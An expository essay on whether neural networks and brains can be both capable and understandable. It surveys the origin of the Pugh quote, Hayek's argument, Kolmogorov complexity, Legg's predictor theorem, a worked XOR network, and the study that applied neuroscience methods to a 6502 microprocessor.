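# Can a Mind or a Neural Network Be Both Capable and Simple Enough to Understand?

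## The saying and the claims inside it

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from numbers adjusted by a training procedure, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such networks recognise images, hold conversations, write software and play chess better than any person. Their builders can print out every number inside one and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the research field that works on this problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." It uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warns that this gap may widen as models grow.

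People often respond to this problem with an old joke that a brain simple enough for us to understand would be too simple to do the understanding. Applied to neural networks, the joke suggests that a model people can understand must be weak, and that only weak systems have explanations.

### Where the saying comes from

The earliest known version is a four-line verse: "If the human brain were so simple / That we could understand it ..." George Edgin Pugh, an American physicist, printed it in 1977 at the head of a chapter of his book *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. He credited it to Emerson M. Pugh and explained in a footnote that this was his father, who said it "around 1938". In *Modern Adage*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2016) traced the saying to that page and found nothing earlier. The 1938 date therefore relies on the son's memory, published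 almost forty years later.

Emerson Martindale Pugh (1896–1981) taught physics at what is now Carnegie Mellon University and worked mostly on the electrical behaviour of magnetic metals, according to his obituary in Physics Today (1982). Retellings often identify the wrong Pugh. Smith's *Comments on AI Quotes* says that George Pugh's father worked on computer memory at IBM for decades, but that was Emerson William Pugh, another of the physicist's sons. He was born on 1 May 1929, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Emerson William Pugh*, so he was eight or nine in 1938 and younger than George, who was born in 1926.

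O'Toole also found two publications from 1980 that credit the saying to the biologist Lyall Watson, though only as online snippets. Weschler, in *A Commonplace Book*, includes John Barrow's version about the universe, in which any universe simple enough to understand completely would be too simple to produce a mind that could understand it.

### Four claims in one joke

The saying uses "simple" first to describe how the brain is built and then to describe how well its owner thinks. It depends on the assumption that a simply built brain would have a weak mind, but includes no argument for this. It also uses "we" for both the people doing the studying and the thing they study. That is reasonable for brains, but not for neural networks, because a researcher who studies a network is not studying herself.

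So the joke contains, or people have read into it, at least four claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

Taken literally, the saying makes the self-understanding claim, which is that no mind can fully understand itself because it would have to be more complex than what it understands. Even if this is true of every individual brain, people could still understand neural networks perfectly well, and a thousand people with notebooks and computers could understand a brain between them. Similarly, a suitcase can't be packed inside itself, but it can hold other things and fit inside a larger suitcase.

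The complexity claim is broader: any system capable enough to be interesting is too complex for humans to understand. The neuroscientist Stephen Smith, of the Allen Institute, leans towards this view, doubting that a simple, easily understood machine could account for human art, science and war. Stephen Wolfram, at Wolfram Science, leans the other way. He argues that because very simple rules can produce highly complex behaviour, quite simple mechanisms might underlie human thinking. A national tax code is a familiar candidate for something nobody understands as a whole. Yet a parliament can make the code easier to read by removing duplicate and expired clauses, without changing the revenue it raises. The tax code therefore fits the complexity claim but not the next one.

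The next claim is that making a system easier to understand makes it less capable (the trade-off claim). If a bus company rounds every departure to the full hour, anyone can memorise the timetable, but the buses will fit people's journeys less well. The trade-off is real in this case, but the original timetable was readable too, so it doesn't follow that we can't understand capable systems.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a Nautilus article by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein from about 2016, shows how researchers then depicted the trade-off. A chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, ranked deep networks (those with many layers) as the most accurate method and the least understandable, and rule-based decision trees as the least accurate and the most understandable.

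The last claim, the worth claim, is that the systems we can explain are the ones whose explanations are not worth having. A bicycle is slower than a motorcycle and easier to understand, so the trade-off claim holds for those two, but knowing how the bicycle's brakes work is still useful to someone about to ride downhill. Bornstein retells a similar case from medicine. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center compared several methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could send the others home. The neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was to send asthma sufferers home. Asthma sufferers had in fact done well, because the hospital had always put them straight into intensive care, so following the rule could have killed people. Rich Caruana and colleagues,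 who reported the episode, reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern, but that nobody would have seen it there. This case is enough to refute the worth claim as a general rule, though it can't establish that more accurate methods are always less readable.

### A network with nine numbers

Suppose a hallway lamp has two switches, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equal to 1 when up and 0 when down. The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Computer scientists call this function XOR.

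A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, then adds the results and a constant (which also counts as one of the network's weights, or parameters). It then squeezes the total into a single number, its activation, here using the function *s*(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns large negative totals into nearly 0, large positive ones into nearly 1, and zero into 0.5. One neuron cannot run the lamp, because if raising either switch alone pushes the total past the mark, raising both pushes it further. The lamp needs two layers, which are rows of neurons, with the first passing its activations to the second. The first layer has two "hidden" neurons, and the second has one output neuron.

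An exercise from the University of Waterloo gives this network partway through training. The first hidden neuron computes *h*₁ = *s*(1 + *x*₁ − *x*₂), the second computes *h*₂ = *s*(1 − *x*₁ + *x*₂), and the output is *s*(1 − *h*₁ − *h*₂). When the first switch is down (*x*₁ = 0) and the second is up (*x*₂ = 1), *h*₁ is *s*(0) = 0.5, *h*₂ is *s*(2) = 0.881, and the output is *s*(−0.381) = 0.406. The right answer is 1. The exercise defines the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, as half the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, which here is 0.176.

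Training now calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With the exercise's step size of 0.1, the output neuron's constant rises from 1 to 1.014 and its weight on *h*₂ goes from −1 to −0.987. Seven of the nine numbers move. The other two multiply the switch that was down, so they did not contribute to the error. With the same input, the output is now 0.413 and the loss is 0.172. Training a large network consists of repeating this step over a great many examples.

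The same wiring solves the lamp problem once the weights are large enough. Set by hand, *h*₁ = *s*(5 + 10*x*₁ − 10*x*₂), *h*₂ = *s*(5 − 10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂) and output *s*(15 − 10*h*₁ − 10*h*₂) will do:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output with *h*₁ stuck at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
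| 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The first hidden neuron stays near 1 unless the second switch alone is up. "Only the second switch is up" is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The hidden neurons and their connections to the output make up a circuit, the set of parts that together carry out one behaviour. The last column shows an ablation, in which the experimenter freezes one part and watches what goes wrong. Here the lamp fails in one of the four cases, the one that the first hidden neuron handled.

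Language models run on the same arithmetic. They take in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and training adjusts them to predict the next token. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks whose layers first let each position in the text draw on earlier positions and then pass the result through ordinary neurons. Karpathy's *microgpt* trains and runs a small one in 200 lines of Python. Kartones, in *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, trained it on 32,033 first names, with 27 possible tokens and 4,192 weights. After 1,000 steps the loss was about 2.65. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, so 2.65 corresponds to about 7 per cent. Guessing evenly among 27 tokens would give under 4 per cent and a loss of 3.3.

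### What "understand" can mean

A patient reader can understand the lamp network in every sense of the word. With a larger system, the reader may understand it in some senses but not others, and much of the disagreement over the saying comes from people who have different senses in mind.

Someone may be able to predict what a system will do without knowing how it works inside, because the output column of the table is enough for that. Bornstein describes a network that answered questions about photographs by looking at one small patch at a time. To determine whether a window had drapes, it looked at the bottom of the picture first and stopped if it found a bed there. Anyone who knows this can guess which bedrooms the network will get wrong without seeing its weights.

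Naming a network's parts is a separate task, and the names can mislead. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski found a neuron in an image network that responded to faces. He then had a program build, pixel by pixel, the picture that would excite a given neuron most. When he constrained the program to images with the structure of real photographs, it produced ghostly but recognisable versions of the expected object. Without the constraint it produced static, to which the network assigned equally high confidence. The label "face neuron" is therefore fair for ordinary photographs but poor for the other images the neuron responds to.

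One can also follow the computation step by step. For neural networks this is always possible in principle, but it often explains little. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have a complete description of a trained network, including every weight and operation, and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. AlexNet, the image classifier that they and Bornstein both use as an example, has over 60 million weights. Checking its multiplications by hand would take lifetimes and would not show how it recognizes a cat.

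Lillicrap and Kording want a short account. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but a three-rule policy that never loses. Go has no comparable set of rules. People have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, largely without success, and any short list of rules leaves out others that would improve play a good deal. Lillicrap and Kording hold that, at least so far, meaningful understanding requires compactness. That standard is demanding, and someone who only wants to know whether a model is about to fail could use a lower one.

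The remaining sense of "understand" is practical and means being able to change the behaviour on purpose. This requires surprisingly little understanding in the other senses. An engineer who wants a network to recognise a new breed of dog adds pictures of it and trains the network again, without knowing which weights will change. Lillicrap and Kording observe that for such changes, knowing the learning rule and the architecture (the plan of the layers) is far more useful than knowing the trained weights.

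### What "simple" can mean

Bornstein's article ends with a workshop on interpretability, where a panel agreed that people can interpret a model only if it is simple but could not agree on what "simple" meant. Three meanings of the word matter for the saying.

One kind of simplicity is having few parts, but this helps understanding less than one would expect. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, had software evolve an electronic circuit to tell two audio tones apart. The result used fewer components than any human engineer would have used, but it was very hard to understand. Some components had no connection to the rest, but the circuit failed without them. Thompson eventually found that they worked through faint electromagnetic interference with their neighbours, and that the same layout stopped working on another batch of components or at a different temperature.

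A thing can also be simple in the sense that it has a short description, however many parts it has. One sentence can describe a chessboard pattern with a million squares. Computer scientists define the length of an object's description precisely as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Trained networks seem complex by this measure. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that nobody could readily compress a network for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that even the compressed networks were unreadable.

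Finally, the recipe for producing the thing may be short, and by this measure the same networks look very simple. Lillicrap and Kording say that a network that can learn to recognise objects can be defined in under 100 lines of code. Willison, in *nanochat*, describes a full conversational model that takes about 8,000 lines and that anybody can train for around $100. A person can read and understand all of that code without knowing anything about what the trained model has learned.

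The recipe is short, though, only if the training data doesn't count as part of it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) calls the dataset the one undeniably non-compact component of deep learning, and asks whether any account of how vision works must include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that something like this is true, because so much of what a capable system knows consists of particular facts. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. These facts can't be derived from a principle, and a system that lacked them would know less about balloons. They still allow that someone might find an intermediate language in which people could describe a trained network compactly enough to write a good one directly, without training.

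## Arguments that a capable system must be too complex to understand

### Hayek's argument about brains

Pugh's verse asserts that a mind cannot understand itself but gives no reason. The economist Friedrich Hayek tried to supply a proof. Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), treats explanation as a kind of sorting. To explain an event, the brain puts each element of it into a class whose behaviour it already knows, then works out what elements of those classes do together. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument is:

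1. To explain a thing fully, a system must classify it in every respect that matters.
2. A system that classifies things must be more complex than any of the things it classifies.
3. No system is more complex than itself.
4. Therefore no system can fully explain itself, or anything as complex as itself.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Hayek defends by counting. He measures the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a sorting system by the number of different responses it can give. A button can belong to at most three of the classes round, metal and black, but a machine that sorts buttons by these properties needs eight responses, one for each combination. For ten yes-or-no properties, it needs 1,024. One of Hayek's own examples is a calculator whose display goes up to 999,999,999. There are 500 million pairs of different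 numbers that add up to that total, and almost as many that add up to 999,999,998, so the number of different sums the calculator can do is far larger than any number it can display.

This reasoning applies different measures to the button and the machine. The machine is metal, grey and not round, so sorting it by the same three properties is no harder than sorting a button. Similarly, a kitchen scale can weigh another scale of the same model. Hayek could answer that weight is only one property, and that a full explanation covers all of them, down to every state the scale might be in. Reading "fully" that strictly makes the second premise much more plausible but the conclusion much weaker, because nobody has a full explanation of a kitchen scale in that sense either.

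A system also doesn't have to hold everything it explains inside itself. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, a simple device that reads the description of any other machine from a paper tape and reproduces its behaviour step by step. The device stays the same size however complicated the other machine is, and only the tape gets longer. People similarly rely on written records and on each other. In algebra, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups runs to more than ten thousand journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and probably no single person has ever had all of it in mind. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory from one brain to science as a whole, and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of individual contributions.

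Hayek allowed that people who knew the principle on which the brain works might build a machine that reproduced the brain's action and predicted what the brain would do. He saw no contradiction in this, since a calculator already solves problems that its designers have not solved.

### Programs that contain their own description

A suitcase can't hold itself, and it is tempting to think that a mind can't hold a complete description of itself for the same reason. Computer programs can. This line of Python prints its own text, exactly, and nothing else:

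`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a gap (written `%r`) where the template itself belongs. The last instruction fills the gap with the template and prints the result. The program doesn't need to contain a complete copy of itself, because it uses the template twice, once as the text with the gap and once as the text that fills it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, now known as the recursion theorem, in 1938. By this theorem, if a program could do something when given its own text, some program can do the same thing without being given its text.

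So self-description is possible, even for very small systems. Predicting one's own behaviour is harder, and here something like Hayek's conclusion holds. Suppose someone claims to have a program that predicts whether any other program will print "yes" or "no". By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that obtains its own text, runs the predictor on it, and prints the opposite of the prediction. The predictor either gets that program wrong or never finishes. Making the predictor larger doesn't help, so this limit has little to do with the relative complexity that Hayek's argument relies on. It also concerns perfect prediction of every case, which is much more than most people mean by understanding.

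Hayek concedes that people may come to understand the brain "in general terms", but holds that they will never derive its particular results. He distinguishes explaining the principle on which something works from explaining its detail. Somebody can know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at constant speed without being able to say exactly how fast a particular clock will run before building it, or know how waves form without being able to predict the shape of the next one. He adds that, strictly speaking, every explanation explains only the principle, and that the difference is one of degree.

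He does try to rule out getting around the limit by explaining the mind one process at a time. He argues that each mental event gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody can fully explain one without explaining the whole. The hallway lamp network has a mild form of this problem. Its first hidden neuron detects that only the second switch is up, but its effect on the lamp depends on the output neuron's weights. Even so, the ablation isolated that neuron's contribution. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same approach works in large systems.

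Hayek's premise that an explainer must be more complex than what it explains would be a reason for optimism about understanding neural networks. By common estimates, a human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, while a language model small enough to run on a good home computer has about 8 billion weights. If greater complexity were the only requirement, people would be well placed to explain the model.

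### Objects that are their own simplest description

The complexity claim applies even when a system isn't studying itself. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested a version of it in a 1948 lecture. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can do anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann asked whether such a description always exists in practice. People recognise triangles that are lopsided, half drawn or made of dots, and a list of everything they would accept as a triangle quickly gets long. A description of visual resemblance in general would be far longer. He thought it possible, though he had no proof, that the wiring of the visual brain was itself the simplest description of what it does.

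Bonini's paradox is that a model of a complex system becomes harder to understand as it becomes more complete, until it is as hard to understand as the system itself. It is named after Charles Bonini, who wrote a detailed computer simulation of a business firm in the early 1960s. Network models that predict the activity of brain cells without explaining it are a more recent example. But the paradox only applies if the model has to be complete. Passengers can use a map of the London Underground because it leaves out the streets, the distances and nearly everything else about London.

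Kolmogorov complexity makes von Neumann's idea precise. Fix a universal machine *U*, which is any computer that can run every program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x* is then

*K*(*x*) = the smallest |*q*| such that *U*(*q*) = *x*,

where *q* is a program and |*q*| its length in bits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because the program would have to quote them. Switching to another universal machine changes *K* by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two. No general method can calculate *K*, although finding a short program proves that it is low.

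A counting argument shows that most objects have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than *n* bits, so at least one string has no program shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. A long book in plain text is about one megabyte, so the weights would fill 16,000 books, which would take 44 years to read at one book a day. A one-book description has 8 million bits, so there are at most 2^8,000,000 different descriptions of that length, but there are 2^128,000,000,000 possible settings of the weights. If the network is incompressible, even a thousand-book description cannot specify it exactly.

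*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the number of weights times the bits needed for each, plus the plan of the layers, only as an upper limit on a network's complexity. The actual complexity may be lower, because training doesn't pick weights at random and different weights can produce the same behaviour. Swapping the two hidden neurons in the lamp network, along with their connections, changes the list of nine numbers but not how the lamp behaves. The calculation also counts the bits needed to copy the weights exactly. Engineers often round the weights of such models to 4 bits with fairly little loss, which cuts the library by three quarters, to 4,000 books, though that is still more than anyone could read.

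### Legg's theorem on powerful predictors

Counting weights can't settle whether capable systems have to be complex, because a large network might be bigger than it needs to be. A theorem in Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) addresses the question directly. It concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. There is no limit on the time, memory or data it can use.

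Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. In symbols, *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*, where *p* is the predictor and *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *p* or *n*.

The proof builds an endless sequence that defeats a given predictor by making each symbol the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier symbols. For example, if the predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the sequence is the simple alternation 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. In general, a program that writes the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and an instruction to flip its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, the sequence that defeats it must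 be more complex than *n*, so the predictor's own complexity can't be much below *n*.

This theorem does not prove that a capable system must be complex, partly because it applies only to predictors that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity. Legg also proves that very simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its first billion symbols are. Slightly more sophisticated predictors learn any sequence that repeats itself. How complex a predictor of English or of protein shapes has to be therefore depends on what English and proteins are like, which the theorem does not address. Allowing some mistakes would not weaken the theorem, because the sequence that defeats a predictor makes every one of its guesses wrong. A predictor that had to be right only 99 per cent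 of the time, but on every sequence of complexity up to *n*, would still need a complexity of at least about *n*.

Another gap in the argument is that a system can have high Kolmogorov complexity and still be easy to understand. Legg's own example of a powerful predictor has complexity only slightly above *n*, about the minimum the theorem permits. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and predicts using one whose output matches the sequence so far. Some of those programs stall, so the predictor needs a way to determine when to stop waiting for them. For this it stores one long number, the count of programs that will keep producing symbols forever. Nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in that number, and the way it works can be explained in a few sentences.

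A further result of Legg's is harder to get around. Past a moderate level of complexity, the analysis of predictors runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and a predictor can be powerful without anyone being able to prove it. If such proofs existed at every level, a short program could search for one and run the predictor it was about, which would make the program powerful despite being short. The result rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but a system can be understood without one, just as a mechanic can understand an engine without a formal proof that it will always start.

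Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, applies Legg's theorem to language models. The training algorithm is fairly simple, but people use the trained model, which is itself a learner because it can pick up new patterns from the text a user gives it. Wyeth takes the theorem as a reason to expect this second learner to be complicated. He calls the essay intuitive speculation, which seems right, since nobody has shown that a language model learns every sequence up to any interesting level of complexity.

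### Explanations that are only nearly right

Legg's theorem is about the system itself, while Rao's is about explanations of it. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function used in place of the model, and counts it as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is below some limit. His central theorem is that an explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the short program for the explanation would also compute the model, contradicting the assumption that the model is more complex.

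This is correct and follows almost immediately from the definition, but the conclusion is very weak because it only requires an account to be wrong about "at least one input". An account of an image classifier could be wrong about a single pattern of static and right about every photograph anyone will ever take.

An explanation simpler than the model can have zero average error if the two differ only on inputs that never occur. Rao's further claim, that any simpler explanation must have some error on average, therefore does not hold as he states it. Suppose nobody in the house ever has both hallway switches up at once. The rule "lit if any switch is up" then has zero average error, although it differs from the lamp's true function, and a single neuron can compute it. Larger models could be simplified much more.

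Some functions have no good short account. One example is a list that gives a random yes or no for every possible input. Rao argues that any account noticeably shorter than the list gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong, but his proof works only for accounts up to about 18 per cent as long as the list. This is because, for a list of *N* answers, there are roughly 2^*k* accounts of *k* bits, and each has a chance of at most about 2^(−0.18*N*) of getting three quarters of the answers right. That is still a serious limit for random lists, but a trained network's answers are unlikely to form one. The network does well on photographs that were not in its training data, which it could not do if no pattern linked them to the ones it was trained on.

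Another argument is that a model with many inputs might take too long to describe. Suppose a model's inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and moving them by some distance changes its output by at most that distance. Rao describes such a model to within 0.1 by dividing the space of inputs into small boxes and recording one value for each. By his formula, one input takes 5 boxes, two take 64, and ten take about a trillion. An image has many thousands of inputs. But these figures show how long a description might have to be, and a particular model may need a far shorter one. For example, a model that always returns 0.5 meets the same condition and can be fully described in one sentence.

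A single decision is easier to explain than a whole model. A smooth model's output barely changes close enough to any one input, so a single number describes it there to within the tolerance. Rao gives a similarly short formula for larger neighbourhoods, but it leaves out the space needed to record a value for each part of the neighbourhood. He concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capability, explanations people can understand and negligible error. That conclusion assumes that an understandable explanation must be short and that one explanation must cover all inputs. A bank that has to tell a customer why it refused her loan can explain only her case and cases like it.

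Lillicrap and Kording are more pessimistic about approximation, for reasons that don't depend on theorems. They argue that heavily compressed systems tend to perform badly in complex domains. Three rules are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for Go, which they estimate has around 10^1600 reasonably likely games. A piece of knowledge that rules out half of those games still leaves about 10^1599.7.

Lillicrap and Kording also consider an analogy that neuroscientists often use. We can predict what a gas will do from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every atom, so perhaps brains have a similar middle level of description. They reply that the atoms in a gas are all alike and keep little trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. They allow that a rough model of something like eye movement could still be useful.

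That is a good argument against replacing a capable system with a short list of rules, but a weaker one against explaining a system that remains in use. A chess commentator can explain why a champion sacrificed a knight without being able to beat her. Likewise, an account of a network might be unable to do the network's job and still help an engineer predict its next mistake. Some researchers test such accounts by how short a proof about the network's behaviour they make possible.

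### Short programs with unreadable behaviour

The arguments so far have been that capable systems have long descriptions. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, a forum post, describes a system that nobody can follow even though its description is very short. The system is a program that uses exhaustive search to play any two-player game that always ends and involves no chance or hidden information. The program lists every position that could arise and marks the finished ones as won, lost or drawn. Then it finds positions from which every move leads to a marked position, marks each with the best result the player to move can get, and repeats this until it reaches the opening position. After that it only has to look up its moves.

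Given enough computing power, this program would never lose a chess game that it could win or draw. No real computer could finish the search, because there are 20 possible first moves, 400 ways to play the first two and 8,902 ways to play the first three, and the numbers keep growing. But programmers have completed the search for endings with up to seven pieces on the board. Some of the forced wins they found take more than 500 moves, and strong players can't explain most of them.

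The program fits in a paragraph, and its full table of moves also has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program generates it. A reader of the post adds that this requires the program to choose between equally good moves by a simple rule. If it chose at random, the table would also have to record every random choice. Yet someone can know a rule perfectly and still be surprised by what follows from it. The post's author argues that the table is what beats the opponent, and that a person would need to fit the table into their head to understand how it wins.

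A smaller game complicates this. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With none left, the player to move has lost. With one, two or three left, she takes them all and wins. With four she loses, because whatever she takes leaves one, two or three for her opponent. Continuing upwards, the search marks 8, 12, 16 and 20 as lost, so the way to win is to leave a multiple of four. The number four appears nowhere in the search program, which is the same one that would play chess. Reading the program therefore doesn't reveal this short method, but people can find it by studying the table of won and lost positions. For most seven-piece chess endings, nobody has found a comparably short method.

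### Whether another design would be easier to read

Lillicrap and Kording find that learning systems also combine a short recipe with an unreadable product, and they apply this idea to brains. Human DNA holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, much of which is redundant, and most of its roughly 20,000 genes carry no information specific to the brain. The instructions for building a brain that can learn must therefore be fairly compact, even if what the brain later learns is not. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should spend more effort on development and learning and less on the finished wiring.

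It is good advice for someone who wants to build or modify such systems, but it is little help to someone who needs to know what a particular model has learned. A commenter on Wyeth's essay poses a dilemma about whether the source code of an intelligent machine contains the fact that tyres are usually black. If it does, it must also contain millions of other facts, and nobody will find it readable. If it doesn't, the code must be a learning algorithm that finds out about tyres for itself. That algorithm may be simple and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3, an early large language model, and reading that code doesn't show what the model learned.

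In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) responds to a common complaint among people who worry about AI, that modern models consist of huge unreadable grids of numbers (matrices) and that researchers should look for something clearer. He argues that a model's representations are hard to read because of what it has learned about, not because it is a neural network. A language model trained on most of what people have written has to represent most of what people write about, and any other kind of program that predicted text equally well would be just as hard to read at first.

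He also compares networks with the alternatives known to work. Every generally intelligent system so far, animal or artificial, consists of many simple connected units. In a brain, these units fire at irregular times and store their connection strengths in living tissue, where researchers can barely measure them. In an artificial network, the units compute in step, and anyone with the file can read every number, copy the network and run it again. If minds have to be built from many simple units, matrices may be among the easier forms to understand. He admits that this doesn't make the matrices themselves any easier to understand, and that researchers had explained only a small part of the large models of the time. His evidence that nothing clearer exists is mainly that nobody has built it, which is suggestive, but a single success could overturn it.

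There is a more optimistic argument from neuroscience. In the early 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that an electric current through certain regions of a rat's brain acted as a reward, and that the rat would change its behaviour to get more. In 1963 Robert Heath reported similar results in people. These researchers had only a few crude electrodes and could not copy, pause or rerun the brains they studied, which had not evolved to be readable. If brains were still this easy to influence, the argument goes, then capable systems that people can partly understand can't be rare, and engineers who aim for readability should be able to do better than evolution.

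Olds and Milner understood the rat in a practical sense, because they could change its behaviour on purpose. They could not follow its computations, and a researcher who finds the region for reward may still not know what the animal is planning. Successes of this kind also get more attention than failures, so this approach may work less often than the record suggests. However, 1a3orn's comparison leaves out that brains keep many functions in nearly the same place from one individual to the next, so what researchers learn from one rat helps them with another. An ordinary artificial network has fewer such fixed places, and if its builders retrain it from different random starting weights, the same function may end up somewhere else.

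## A microchip and a worm whose wiring is fully known

Olds and Milner had a few crude electrodes in a rat's brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether better access would lead to much more understanding, using a system that engineers already understand. The system was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors (switches that a voltage turns on or off) connect. The simulation they built from this map runs the original games and shows the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

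Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip, with complete data and no measurement error, and compared the results with what engineers know about it.

### What the methods of neuroscience found in the chip

An algorithm designed to discover types of brain cell first sorted the transistors in one region by their connections. One group held stored values from one tick of the chip's clock to the next, other groups mostly reversed signals, and another controlled the flow of data between three small memory stores and their shared wires. These functions are real, but a biologist would probably conclude that the chip contains several types of transistor, when it has only one, and would still not know how the functions combine to run a game.

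Next, they broke the transistors one at a time by fixing each in the "on" position, and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Breaking any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one. Breaking any of the rest made no difference. The 186 belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, though someone used to studying brain injuries might call the ones needed only for Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors". The finding would probably not carry over to other games.

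The same kind of experiment worked on the hallway lamp network because the table covered every possible input and the network had only one job. A game starting up uses many of the chip's functions at once and leaves others idle. Jonas and Kording think breaking transistors would have taught them much more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition.

Neuroscientists often describe a brain cell by its tuning curve, a plot of how often it fires against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel that the game had just drawn. A few transistors switched on much more often at some brightness levels than at others, and some had a curve with a single peak. None of the five transistors whose curves Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting the brightness. The researchers'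 best guess is that the games draw brighter and darker pixels at different stages, when the chip is also doing different work.

Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost no correlation, which suggests that each works independently, but shuffling the recordings between transistors greatly changed how often many of them switched on together. Shuffling would not have this effect if the transistors were independent. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly correlated groups in living tissue, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact, but the chip produces it with only simple switches.

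Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity over regions, much as a brain scanner does. The averages had rhythms that looked like real brain signals and differed between regions, but the rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence which others gave some correct answers, but for Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, the store that holds the results of arithmetic, on the other stores.

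The most ambitious analysis applied dimension reduction to recordings from all 3,510 transistors. This method looks for a small number of signals that can be added together in different proportions to approximate every recording. Jonas and Kording chose six signals because that number gave the most readable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These findings are true and important, but they don't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

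The study was limited to the games' start-up and to methods that students learn, so newer methods might do better. Jonas and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists wouldn't understand a processor with their current approaches, not that they never could. Even this narrow conclusion shows that complete data doesn't automatically lead to understanding.

### Why engineers understand the chip

Engineers understand the 6502 because its designers built it in levels, and people can describe each level without referring to the one below. For example, two transistors in a row can make a NAND gate, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Anyone who knows that rule can predict the gate's output without thinking about voltages.

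Four NAND gates can compute XOR, the function that controlled the hallway lamp. XOR also gives the last digit of the sum of two binary digits: 0 + 0 is 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are 1, and 1 + 1 is 10, which leaves 0 and carries the 1. A few more gates handle the carrying, making a one-digit adder, and eight of these chained together can add any two numbers up to 255. An engineer can use the result knowing only that it adds two numbers.

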